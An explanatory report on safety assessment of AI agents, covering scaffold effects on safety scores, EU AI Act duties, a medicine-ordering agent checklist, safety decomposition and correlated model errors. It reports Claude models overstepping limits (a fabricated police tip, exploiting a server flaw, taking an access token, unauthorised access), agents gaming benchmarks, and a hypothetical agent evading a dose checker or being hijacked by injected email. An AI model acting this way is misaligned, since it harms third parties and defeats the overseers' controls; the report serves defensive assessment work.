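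The scaffold can affect how an agent solves a problem as well as whether it succeeds. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), which also used CORE-Bench, agents in one scaffold fixed faults directly 82% of the time, compared with 49% in another. A safety assessor may be more concerned about an agent that works around an obstacle than about one that fails.

### Safety in chat and safety with tools

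Most published safety scores come from models that answered prompts without a scaffold. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether those scores hold when models run inside one. Six leading models answered largely the same questions directly and through three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored answers. The four benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

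Two of the scaffolds made little difference. One had the model alternate between reasoning and acting, and the other used several instances of the model. Each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, within the two-point margin that Gringras had decided in advance to treat as equivalent. The third, map-reduce, splits a question among several workers and combines their answers. It lowered the average by 7.3 points, or about one extra failure in every 14 questions.

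Much of that drop probably came from the format of the test. The map-reduce scaffold usually lost the multiple-choice options when it split up a question, so the workers answered an open question. Changing the format alone moved scores by about 5 to 20 points. When Gringras used a scaffold that gave three workers the whole question, the models passed 772 of 1,100 multiple-choice items, the same number as without it.

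The averages hide large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A company that tested its scaffold with Llama 4 and then switched to Opus would have had the wrong idea even of the direction of the effect. (Gringras used Opus 4.6 to build most of the test software, and asks for an independent team to repeat the work.)

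These benchmarks grade what a model writes, but studies that give models tools and grade what they do report much worse results. Gringras cites a test of 16 models on 2,000 agent cases in which none scored above 60% for safety, and another in which agents behaved unsafely in 51 to 73% of scenarios where unsafe behaviour was possible. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reports that in Anthropic's own testing, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more willing to help with harmful tasks, including small steps towards chemical weapons, when they operated a computer through its screen.

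The chat and agent scores come from different tests, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of adding tools. A scaffold can also make a model safer. Gringras cites researchers who improved safety by 79% using multi-agent scaffolds found through automated search. The agent builder can therefore treat the medical model's scores as background, but it needs to test the combination it will sell.

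### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip about a sighting it had invented. The police later found the tip in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

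The *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (2025) records that Anthropic had assessed this model before release, including in "agentic" roles. The company says the model was only producing example content. The same text would have been harmless in a chat window, but it became a false report to the police because the agent had live internet access and could submit forms.

The instructions also failed to rule out submitting forms, although they barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving out personal data or sending anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of these instructions. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it.

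Anthropic describes most of the other behaviour as "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. For example, when Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a tool on a university's server, it found a flaw in a script there and used the flaw to run commands. Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the fee. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact.

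An agent may also have more access than its developers think. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An assessor who relied on the written test plan would have recorded that the agent had no internet access. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents because it left out a set of runs that had also been online.

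The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, deliberately left internet access on when it tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, the underlying rate could be from about 11% to 35%. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that Anthropic's released models normally have, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a finished product would do this.

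Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. It has also built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier blocks a flagged action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic tested its new tooling on the cases in the October report and it blocked all of them. This is reassuring about those cases, although Anthropic already knew what to look for.

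The developer of a base model can test for persistence before release, because it is a tendency of the model. But the amount of harm it causes depends on which websites, accounts and credentials an agent builder later gives the model access to.

### Two sets of EU rules

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent typically contains at least one general-purpose model and counts as an AI system, since it usually has an interface. The rules for both models and systems therefore apply. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

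Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, point out that an agent built on another company's model creates two regulated objects, which may have different providers. The companies in the example have these roles:

| Company | Role under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Base developer | Provider of a general-purpose model |
| Fine-tuner | Not a model provider, under the one-third rule; a system provider if it sells the model with a chat interface |
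| Agent builder | Provider of an AI system |
| Hospital that buys the agent | Deployer, meaning an organisation that uses a system under its own authority |

The Act defines the provider of a system much as it defines the provider of a model, but it also includes anyone who develops a system and puts it into service under their own name, even for in-house use. A hospital that built the same agent for its own pharmacy would therefore be both provider and deployer.

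The agent builder's obligations depend mainly on whether its agent is high-risk. Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. Most agents have a similar internal design, but one that ranks job applicants is high-risk while one that writes code usually isn't.

The medicine-ordering agent may or may not be high-risk under the AI Act, depending on what it does. If it only restocks a hospital's shelves, it is not obviously on the Act's list of high-risk uses and is unlikely to be a medical device. If it also chooses the medicine or dose for a particular patient, it is probably a medical device that needs an outside body's approval under the EU's device rules. It would then be high-risk under the Act.

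The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep logs, make human oversight possible and meet requirements for accuracy and cybersecurity. Before sale, the provider must show in a conformity assessment that it has done so. The 2026 postponement moved the start of these duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as the dosing version of the agent, and to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list.

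### When a change creates a new provider

Someone who buys a finished agent can become its provider by changing it. Article 25 of the AI Act names three ways for this to happen:

1. A company puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
2. It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

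Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change made after the system is on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed. Unlike the one-third rule for models, this definition does not depend on compute.

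Suppose a hospital buys the dosing agent, which requires a pharmacist to approve every order, and then switches off the approval step to save time. The original assessment didn't allow for this change, which undermines the human oversight that the Act requires. The hospital has probably become the provider of a high-risk system, even though the agent's weights and code are the same.

The third route applies to the simpler agent. If the agent builder sells it for restocking shelves and a hospital starts using it to choose patients' medicines, the hospital replaces the builder as the provider of that particular system. The builder must still cooperate with the hospital and supply the information the hospital needs, unless the builder clearly stated beforehand that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. A sensible builder would include that statement in its terms of sale, which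 would leave the hospital with all the duties and little help.

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its component suppliers, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. On its face, the rule would therefore require an agreement between the agent builder and whoever supplied its open-weight model. It is hard to see how this would work in practice, because people who download a model from a public site rarely agree to anything with its developer beyond a licence.

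The definition also doesn't settle how to treat an agent that stores notes about earlier tasks and so can behave differently after six months, although nobody has modified it. The Act lets the provider of a system that keeps learning describe the expected changes in advance, and those do not count as substantial modifications. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace the changes in its behaviour. They based this partly on January 2026 working drafts of the technical standards, and the final standards may offer a way to comply. For now, a provider that can't explain why its agent behaves differently from the version it assessed would have a weak case that the agent complies.

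### Agents that are not high-risk

Nobody in the chain has a duty under the Act to check whether the agent that only restocks shelves orders the right medicine. The base developer doesn't have to test its model for safety, and the fine-tuner has no duties as a model provider. The agent builder provides a system, but the high-risk duties don't apply to it.

A few rules still apply. The Act prohibits systems that manipulate people harmfully or exploit their vulnerabilities, and the Commission notes that agents may need built-in safeguards to avoid this. Since August 2026, transparency rules have also covered agents that interact with people or generate content. These rules are useful, but an agent that discloses it is an AI can still make harmful mistakes, such as ordering the wrong medicine.

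More assessment would be available if the agent builder had chosen a systemic-risk model. The provider of such a model has to consider the model's autonomous abilities and its use in agents, and the Commission can consider autonomy and tool use when deciding whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk. However, a model provider with thousands of customers can't test each one's combination of tools. It can report whether the model tends to work around restrictions, but it can't know that a particular pharmacy's account has no spending limit.

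Other laws fill part of the gap. Nannini and colleagues count eight further sets of EU rules that may apply to an agent, including those on data protection, cybersecurity and product liability. The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so a patient injured by an agent sold after 9 December 2026 may be able to claim compensation from its builder. This liability gives the builder a good reason to test the agent, but the directive doesn't specify any tests.

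### What agent makers disclose

*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), the first public database of deployed agents, draws on public documents and correspondence with developers. Its main finding was that developers generally gave ample information about their agents' abilities and uses but little about safety and risk management. A hospital comparing agents before buying one will therefore find much less about their safety than about what they can do.

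*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), the latest edition, describes 30 agents under six categories, with separate ones for evaluation, safety, and autonomy and control. The index concentrates on the most widely deployed products, so it probably would not include a specialised medicine-ordering agent. The hospital could still use the categories as a list of questions for the agent builder.

A developer's report on its model can't replace such answers. The system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 reported how the model performed in Anthropic's tests, but it couldn't list what the model could submit in someone else's scaffold.

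### A checklist for the medicine-ordering agent

The agent builder can organise its own assessment around six items: tools, permissions, reversibility, memory, oversight and updates to the model. The first three fit in a table, with one row for each tool:

| Tool | Harm to plan for | Can someone undo it? | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read stock levels | An order based on a misread figure | Yes, before dispatch | Unrestricted |
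| Read prescriptions | Patient data ends up in an email | No | Current patients only |
| Send an order | A patient gets the wrong medicine | For two hours, until dispatch | Approved products, with a daily limit for each |
| Email the supplier | The agent accepts an unsuitable substitute | Sometimes | Fixed templates only |
| Change the delivery address | Medicines go to a thief | No, once delivered | Removed |

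The list of tools should be based on what the agent's account can do. The simplest way to check is to have a tester log in with the agent's credentials and try each action, including actions that aren't in its instructions. In this example, the supplier's website lets any customer change the delivery address, so the agent could too until the builder removed that permission.

The permissions belong in ordinary software that the model can't override. Nannini and colleagues also place the control of an agent's privileges outside the model. Instructions in a prompt are a weak barrier, particularly here, because medical fine-tuning made the real Apertus model much worse at following them. A list of permitted actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones, which can have gaps like the one that let Claude Haiku 4.5 submit a police form. The limit on each product should apply to the day's total,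 because a persistent agent could get around a limit on single orders by splitting a large order in two.

Holding each order for two hours makes a wrong order reversible only if somebody looks at it during that time. Emergency orders can't wait, so the builder needs a separate route for them, preferably straight to a pharmacist.

**Memory** can make an agent keep acting on one unusual event long after it has passed. Suppose a ward needs twice its normal supply of a painkiller during one bad week, and the agent saves a note that this ward always wants double. The agent may go on ordering too much for months. A supplier could also plant a false note through an email. The builder should log every change to the memory, keep earlier copies that can be restored, and run the same test orders with an empty memory and with one built up over several months of use.

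The builder should measure how much time oversight takes. If a pharmacist spends 30 seconds on each of 500 orders a day, approval takes more than four hours, and the pharmacist is likely to become careless. The builder can place deliberate errors in a test queue and count how many the pharmacist catches. If the pharmacist misses too many, the builder might require approval only for new products, unusual quantities and high-risk medicines. How far such a safeguard can lower the agent's own tier depends on how independent the safeguard is of the agent.

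The builder also has to decide how many test orders are enough. An agent that handles 300 realistic orders without a serious error could still have a serious error rate of 1%, or five a day at 500 daily orders. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a serious error. These would cost about $55,000 at the average in Kapoor and colleagues' study, just under $2 a run, plus the cost of building a simulated supplier. The test orders would also have to be varied, since 30,000 runs of a few simple cases would prove very little.

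Testers should examine the agent's logs as well as its final orders. When Kapoor and colleagues did this, they found that some agents had booked flights with the wrong credit card and others had looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task. An ordering agent could similarly send the right medicine to the right ward but charge it to another hospital.

Model updates can change the agent without its builder doing anything. Kapoor and colleagues found that some companies that host models change the weights at the same address without notice, and that services that resell access may supply differently quantised versions under the same name. The agent builder can avoid this by running the medical model on its own servers and checking the hash of the weights file. If it uses a hosted copy, it needs to test regularly for changes.

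One option is to run 200 fixed test orders every night. If the agent normally gets 1% of them wrong, it will make about two errors a night. An alarm set at six errors would go off by chance about once every two months. If the error rate rose to 5%, the alarm would have a 93% chance of going off on the first night. After an alarm, the agent can keep drafting orders for a pharmacist to send until someone has found the cause. For the high-risk version of the agent, the builder should describe planned model updates and their tests in the original conformity assessment, so that a routine update is less likely to count as a substantial modification.

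## Splitting a tier among the parts of an AI system

Thorough testing of a language model is expensive, and the agent builder has to repeat much of it whenever the model changes, so the builder may prefer to put a safeguard around the model and test the safeguard thoroughly instead. If a simple program blocks every overdose, perhaps the medical model needs only a light assessment, even though an overdose could kill. Car makers do something similar when they pair a carefully developed safety chip with an ordinary processor.

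Splitting a tier can work for an AI system if the hazard is narrow and the safeguard is a conventional program that could prevent the harm by itself. It doesn't work if the safeguard is another language model made from the same base, because the two models will probably make many of the same mistakes.

### Conditions for a lower tier

An engineer would put the agent in the top tier if it chose each patient's dose and sent the order with no pharmacist checking routine orders. The AI Act places its high-risk duties on the provider of the whole system and has no procedure for dividing them among the parts. Splitting the tier among the parts would therefore change where the builder focuses its testing, but not the builder's legal duties.

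Before the medical model could take a lower tier than the agent, four conditions would have to hold:

1. The builder has defined the hazard. "The agent harms a patient" is too vague to guard against. "The agent orders more than the patient's maximum daily dose" is something a tester can check.
2. The safeguard is sufficient on its own. It would prevent the overdose even if the model made the worst possible mistake.
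3. The model and the safeguard are independent. No single cause can defeat both, and the model can't disable or mislead the safeguard.
4. The builder still assesses the complete agent at the top tier, which includes testing the parts together and having someone else review the argument for independence.

These conditions come from the car and aircraft rules, under which a component that serves several functions also takes the highest level among them. The builder therefore has to meet the conditions for every hazard that would put the model in the top tier. A safeguard against overdoses, for example, isn't enough if allergies would also put the model there.

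### The model alone

In the simplest design, the model's order goes straight to the supplier. A single wrong output can cause an overdose, so the model must meet the agent's full tier by itself, including passing the roughly 30,000 test orders needed to show a very low rate of serious errors.

An instruction such as "never exceed the maximum dose" doesn't count as a second part, because the same model has to read and apply it. Asking the model to check its own answer has the same weakness. If it wrongly classes an adult dose as safe for a child, it may well repeat the error when it checks.

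### The model with a fixed dose-limit checker

The second design adds an ordinary program between the agent and the supplier. Pharmacists write a table that sets, for each medicine and patient group, the largest single dose, the largest daily dose and the shortest interval between doses. The program looks up the patient, adds the new order to what the patient has already received that day, and blocks any order that breaks a limit and sends it to a pharmacist.

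The checker would prevent an overdose whatever the model did, provided that the two have no weakness in common. An analysis of shared causes might find these:

| Shared cause or chain | What happens | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The checker takes the patient's weight from the model's order | The model writes 61 kg for a child of 16 kg, and the checker applies the adult limit | Read the weight from the hospital record |
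| A language model wrote the table of limits | The same wrong limit appears in the model and the table | Pharmacists write the table from a published reference |
| The agent's account can edit the table or reach the supplier directly | The agent gets round the checker | Only the checker holds the supplier's password |
| The order doesn't state the unit | The checker reads "5" as milligrams and the supplier as millilitres | Reject any order without a unit |

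A language model could easily end up writing the checker too. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes how cheap AI-written code has led people to experiment with producing many versions of the same program. If the builder asked the medical model or a closely related one to write the checker, the two parts would share an origin, even if the checker looked like a conventional program.

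With the remedies in place, the design resembles the car rules' split of a D requirement into D(D) and QM(D), in which all the special development work goes into one part. Putting that work into the checker is practical because the checker is much simpler than the model. The table has a daily limit for each of 2,000 products and four groups of patients, so testing just below, at and above every limit would take 24,000 tests, which an ordinary computer could run in minutes. A similar number of test orders for the model would cover a tiny fraction of the prescriptions and emails it might have to read.

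The Delegation Risk Framework's *ASIL Decomposition (Automotive)*, a web page that applies the car rules to AI, instead assigns level B to both the model and a rule-based check. It derives this split by multiplying failure probabilities, which is a mistaken method. The split is also hard to carry out, because it isn't clear what development process would qualify a language model for level B. Giving the checker the full level avoids that question.

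The harder problem is the number of other hazards:

| Hazard | Does the dose checker prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Dose above the limit | Yes |
| Weekly medicine ordered every day | Only if the table includes intervals |
| Medicine the patient is allergic to | No, but a check against the allergy record would |
| Safe dose of the wrong medicine | No |
| Urgent order blocked by mistake | No, the checker causes it |

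The second row describes a real danger. Patients with arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and some have died after taking it daily by mistake. A checker that assessed each dose separately would approve all of those daily doses.

The checker cannot use a simple table to catch a wrong medicine, because the right one depends on the diagnosis. If the agent chooses treatments freely, the model therefore stays in the top tier unless a pharmacist compares each order with the patient's record. A pharmacist who read only the model's summary would repeat its mistakes. The builder could also narrow the product, for instance by limiting the agent to repeating a doctor's prescriptions. The checker could then compare each order with the prescription, which would give every hazard in the table of hazards except the last a conventional safeguard and could justify a lower tier for the model.

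The builder should also count how many orders the checker blocks. If blocks rise from 2 a day to 20, the model has probably changed, leaving patients to rely on the checker alone.

### Evidence from separately written programs

A dose table and a language model work so differently that they are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance. Two parts of the same kind are more likely to do so, even if separate people build them. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. The expected benefit of n-version programming, in which several teams' programs vote on the result, depended on that independence.

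Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one carefully tested specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had been through several million tests.

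Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Given their individual failure rates, this would have happened on about 127 inputs if the failures had been independent. Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs.

About half of the faults involved more than one program, and the shared faults that the researchers examined all affected programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact mathematics but not in a computer's limited-precision arithmetic. More than one programmer overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson blamed neither fault on the specification. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people working independently make mistakes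 in the same places.

The experiment used students and one small program. Knight and Leveson concluded that a system built from multiple versions may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that multiple versions are useless. Some supporters of the method attacked the work, and Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

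Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that programs fail independently in the most critical systems, which need very high reliability. To show that two programs fail together less than once in 100 million cases, a tester would need about 300 million cases without a joint failure. The evidence for independence therefore has to come mainly from the design, which is why car engineers look for shared causes of failure instead of counting joint failures.

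### Shared errors between language models

Language models have more in common than those students did, because their developers train them by similar methods on much of the same public text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choices. For a second set of 349 models, tested on questions that were harder to guess, the figures were 42% and 13%.

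Related models agreed more often. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which is based on a relative of the other, chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. But more accurate models also tended to share errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. An agent builder therefore can't assume that two models err independently just because they come from different companies.

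Asking more models doesn't necessarily produce a more accurate answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

These figures show which mistakes models make when both are wrong, but not how often both are wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured the latter by having pairs of models judge the same true and false claims. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is:

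p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. The table applies the formula to two checks that each miss 1% of dangerous orders:

| Correlation | Missed by both | Out of 10,000 dangerous orders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.01% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 11 |
| 0.25 | 0.26% | 26 |
| 0.36 | 0.37% | 37 |
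| 1 (identical errors) | 1% | 100 |

If a tenth of each check's failures came from a cause that made both checks fail, the correlation between their failures would be about 0.1. Those shared failures alone would let through 0.1% of dangerous orders, ten times as many as two independent checks would.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, and found an average correlation of 0.25 between the models' written answers. They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one type of probe, the correlation was 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. These models were wrong far more than 1% of the time, so the correlations may not hold for rare mistakes.

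Choosing a reviewer from another family barely changed the number of shared errors in that study. Two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for two from different families, and with a second type of probe, pairs from different families shared slightly more errors. This was partly because the models made so many mistakes that about half of the overlap would have occurred by chance. For checks that each miss only 1%, nearly all of the overlap comes from the correlation. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would then reduce the joint misses from 37 to 27 in 10,000, which is useful but still 27 times as many as with independent checks.

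### The model with a second language model as reviewer

In the third design, a second model reads each order and approves or rejects it. The builder fine-tuned this reviewer from the same 70-billion-parameter base as the medical model. Its advantage over the dose table is that it could catch a safe dose of the wrong medicine.

It fails the third condition, though. Both models learned their general medical knowledge from the same original training data, so both may have kept the same error about a medicine. They may also misread the same abbreviation on a prescription. If the reviewer sees the supplier's email, an instruction hidden in it to take over the agent could work on both models. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated the less accurate ones because it marked wrong answers as correct whenever it made the same mistake.

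The reviewer therefore can't justify a lower tier for the medical model. By the logic of the car rules, a builder that relied on this pair would have to assess two models at the top tier instead of one.

The reviewer may still be worth adding to the design with the dose checker, as an extra for which the builder claims no credit. A reviewer that caught only half of the wrong-medicine orders would prevent a lot of harm.

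The builder can measure how much the two models' errors overlap by giving both a few thousand orders in which pharmacists have planted mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues propose a cheaper test that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The tester gives each model two statements of which exactly one must be true, such as "this dose is above the patient's limit" and "this dose is within the patient's limit". If both models accept both statements, they must have accepted the same false one.

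A good result on this cheaper test proves little, because both models may consistently choose the wrong statement and reject the right one. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer "yes", Gorbett and colleagues found that the test revealed 30% to 78% of the errors the models shared in their written answers.

### How standards bodies treat AI components

The standards bodies for functional safety (safety that depends on equipment working correctly) prefer designs like the one with the dose checker. ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers three uses of AI: inside a safety function, as a system that a conventional safety function guards, and as a tool for developing safety functions.

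TR 5469 classifies an AI component by usage level and technology class, and *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) explains and applies both. The usage level describes how much safety depends on the component. It runs from A1, where AI makes automated decisions inside a safety system, to D, where AI is outside the safety function and can't affect it. The technology class describes whether engineers can develop and review the component with existing techniques. They can do so fully for class I and partly for class II, but not for class III. A large language model would probably be in class III.

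The hydrogen project uses AI to predict how a leak will spread, so that operators understand what is happening. The AI is at usage level D because a separate emergency shutdown system with conventional logic provides the protection. The medical model would also be at level D if the dose checker were the safety function and the model could not interfere with it. A language model used as a reviewer would be part of the safety function, so its technology class would be a problem.

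ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, TS 22440. BSI, the British standards body, says the reason is that existing general standards for functional safety don't cover AI comprehensively. Part 1 will set requirements, including for conventional functions that keep an AI system safe, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body. Part 3, which covers examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

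In 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI assurance for cars. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) discusses it alongside a difficulty that affects any such specification. Classical safety engineering gives yes-or-no answers, while a generative model samples each output from a range of possibilities. The dose checker avoids this difficulty because an order is either above the limit or not.

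Car engineers have to look for shared weaknesses as well as shared faults. A camera and a laser scanner can both work correctly and still miss the same pedestrian in fog. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* extends the analysis of dependent failures to such technological shortcomings. These shortcomings are the main concern with two language models, because both can have learned the same falsehood without either malfunctioning.

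Aviation has the most specific limits. In a concept paper of March 2024, EASA said it would initially accept AI components only if they contained nothing at the two highest assurance levels, A and B. It also ruled out lowering the level of any item inside an AI component, so a developer couldn't put two models in one component and use each to justify a lower level for the other. Different AI components in a system may have different levels.

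If these limits keep AI at level C or below, the aircraft assignment table allows only one pairing for catastrophic failure conditions, with a conventional part at A and an AI part at C, so two language models couldn't share the function at any combination of levels.

EASA also suggests monitoring an AI component's output and switching to a traditional backup when the output is wrong, with requirements for independence between them. The backup can make up for incomplete evidence about how the model learned or why it gives certain outputs, but not for gaps in the safety or security assessment.

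The 2024 paper didn't cover advanced automation. EASA (2026) reports publishing a proposed new issue in June 2026, after a first formal rule proposal in November 2025. According to mefby's essay *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the new issue would allow large language models under strict limits on how critical their function is. It would also allow the assurance level to drop by one if AI demonstrably made operations safer overall, but never for the most catastrophic failures or below a set floor. This reduction would be based on the AI's safety benefits and wouldn't depend on a second part that guards against the AI.

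EASA takes a similar approach to AI tools that aviation companies use in their own work. A company that relies on a tool's output should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk, but the tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies everything it produces.

### Objections to the analogy

This method can't lower the tier of a general assistant or of a coding agent with open internet access, because a builder can't design a sufficient safeguard against a hazard it hasn't thought of. A car's steering can go wrong in a limited number of ways, and engineers can list most of them, but no such list exists for a general-purpose agent. For example, nobody had anticipated that Claude Haiku 4.5 would send the police a false tip.

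Decomposition also depends on having a requirement that can be divided among the parts. An agent may be asked to "order the right medicine for this patient", but nobody can write that out as a complete set of rules. EASA acknowledges that developers may find it difficult to describe an AI system's behaviour fully the way they do for conventional systems, by passing requirements down to its parts. Pilots have objected to treating this difficulty as a reason for any relaxation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the European Cockpit Association's view that the label "AI" doesn't make a lower level of control or understanding possible or necessary.

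The most serious objection is that an AI agent, unlike a broken motor, may work against its safeguard by looking for another way to complete its task. If the checker blocked an order, for example, an ordering agent might choose a product with a different code or record a higher weight for the patient.

Ordinary reliability figures don't allow for this. Suppose the checker misses 1% of dangerous orders, and the agent resubmits a blocked order in 50 different forms. If each form has a separate 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%. The checker therefore has to stop accepting orders for that patient after the first block until a pharmacist has reviewed the case. The agent also must not have write access to patient records or anything else the checker reads. Testers should tell the agent to try to get a dangerous order past the checker, because waiting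 for random errors wouldn't reveal this weakness.

These objections are much weaker for a product with a narrow job. The builder of an agent that repeats existing prescriptions needs only a rule that every order must match a prescription, not a complete description of good medical judgement. The builder also doesn't need to foresee everything the model might try, as long as the model can reach the outside world only through the checker. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) proposes a similar starting point for robots. It defines a series of levels, and at the first one that supports any claim of trustworthiness, a robot has a narrow, largely predefined task, and independent limits on its speed, force and workspace apply whatever its software does.

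The lower tier would then apply to the medical model only within that product. The model would return to the top tier if another company put it into an agent that chose treatments, or if the builder let it email suppliers freely, because the dose checker would no longer cover the most serious hazards.

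## Dividing the duty between original developers and modifiers

When the medical model passes to another company, lawmakers have to decide who, if anyone, must assess it again. They can give the duty to the company that trained the base model, to the company that changed it, or to neither, leaving the courts to deal with any harm. Williams and colleagues compared these three policies for the EU and the UK in March 2025.

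### Three policies for modified models

A law that regulates modifiers directly might require them to register with an authority, update the original documentation, test the modified model, restore weakened safeguards or report incidents. The authority could then act against a company that had made a model dangerous without going through the original developer. The main objection is that there are so many modifiers. Compliance costs are hardest for small companies to bear, and some would leave the market or ignore the rules. There may also be too few people who can write a good safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use.

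Lawmakers could instead make original developers limit the risk from modifications. A developer might have to test likely modifications before release, vet its customers, watch for fine-tuning on weapons data, or block fine-tuning that exceeds a set share of the original compute, such as 10%. This keeps the number of regulated companies small, and several large developers already do some of it. But most of these measures work only when customers fine-tune through the developer's own servers. For an open-weight model, the developer can do little beyond testing before release, setting licence terms and providing documentation.

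This policy can also stifle innovation. A developer that is responsible for its customers' changes may ban harmless ones, or store customers' data for long periods to prove that it is monitoring them. The policy also makes it easy for a developer to evade a ban on training on certain data by setting up a subsidiary to do the training as a "modifier".

The third policy adds no new duties and relies on voluntary guidance and tort law, which lets people who are harmed sue for compensation. Tort law can deal with risks that nobody foresaw, and it costs a company little unless its product hurts someone. But an injured patient may have to show which company was careless and that its carelessness caused the injury, without knowing much about how the model works. Guidance can be issued quickly, but companies can easily ignore it, although a court may use it to decide what reasonable care would have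 been.

### Which modifiers to cover

Williams and colleagues would ideally regulate a modifier only if it has probably raised a risk to an unacceptable level and giving it a duty would meaningfully reduce that risk. Any practical criterion should track risk, be easy to measure and hard to game, and not cover too many companies.

They recommend issuing guidance in any case, and including modification risks in whatever rules apply to original developers. Governments should then watch for harm from modified models and add duties for a small group of modifiers if the other measures prove too weak. Three questions would identify that group:

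1. Does the law already regulate the original model? If not, the modifier has no duty.
2. Did the modifier significantly alter the safeguards, either on purpose or knowingly? If so, it is covered.
3. Does it have another reason to believe that the change could have created an unacceptable risk? Examples are a warning from the original developer, a large gain on dangerous tasks, or heavy use of compute.

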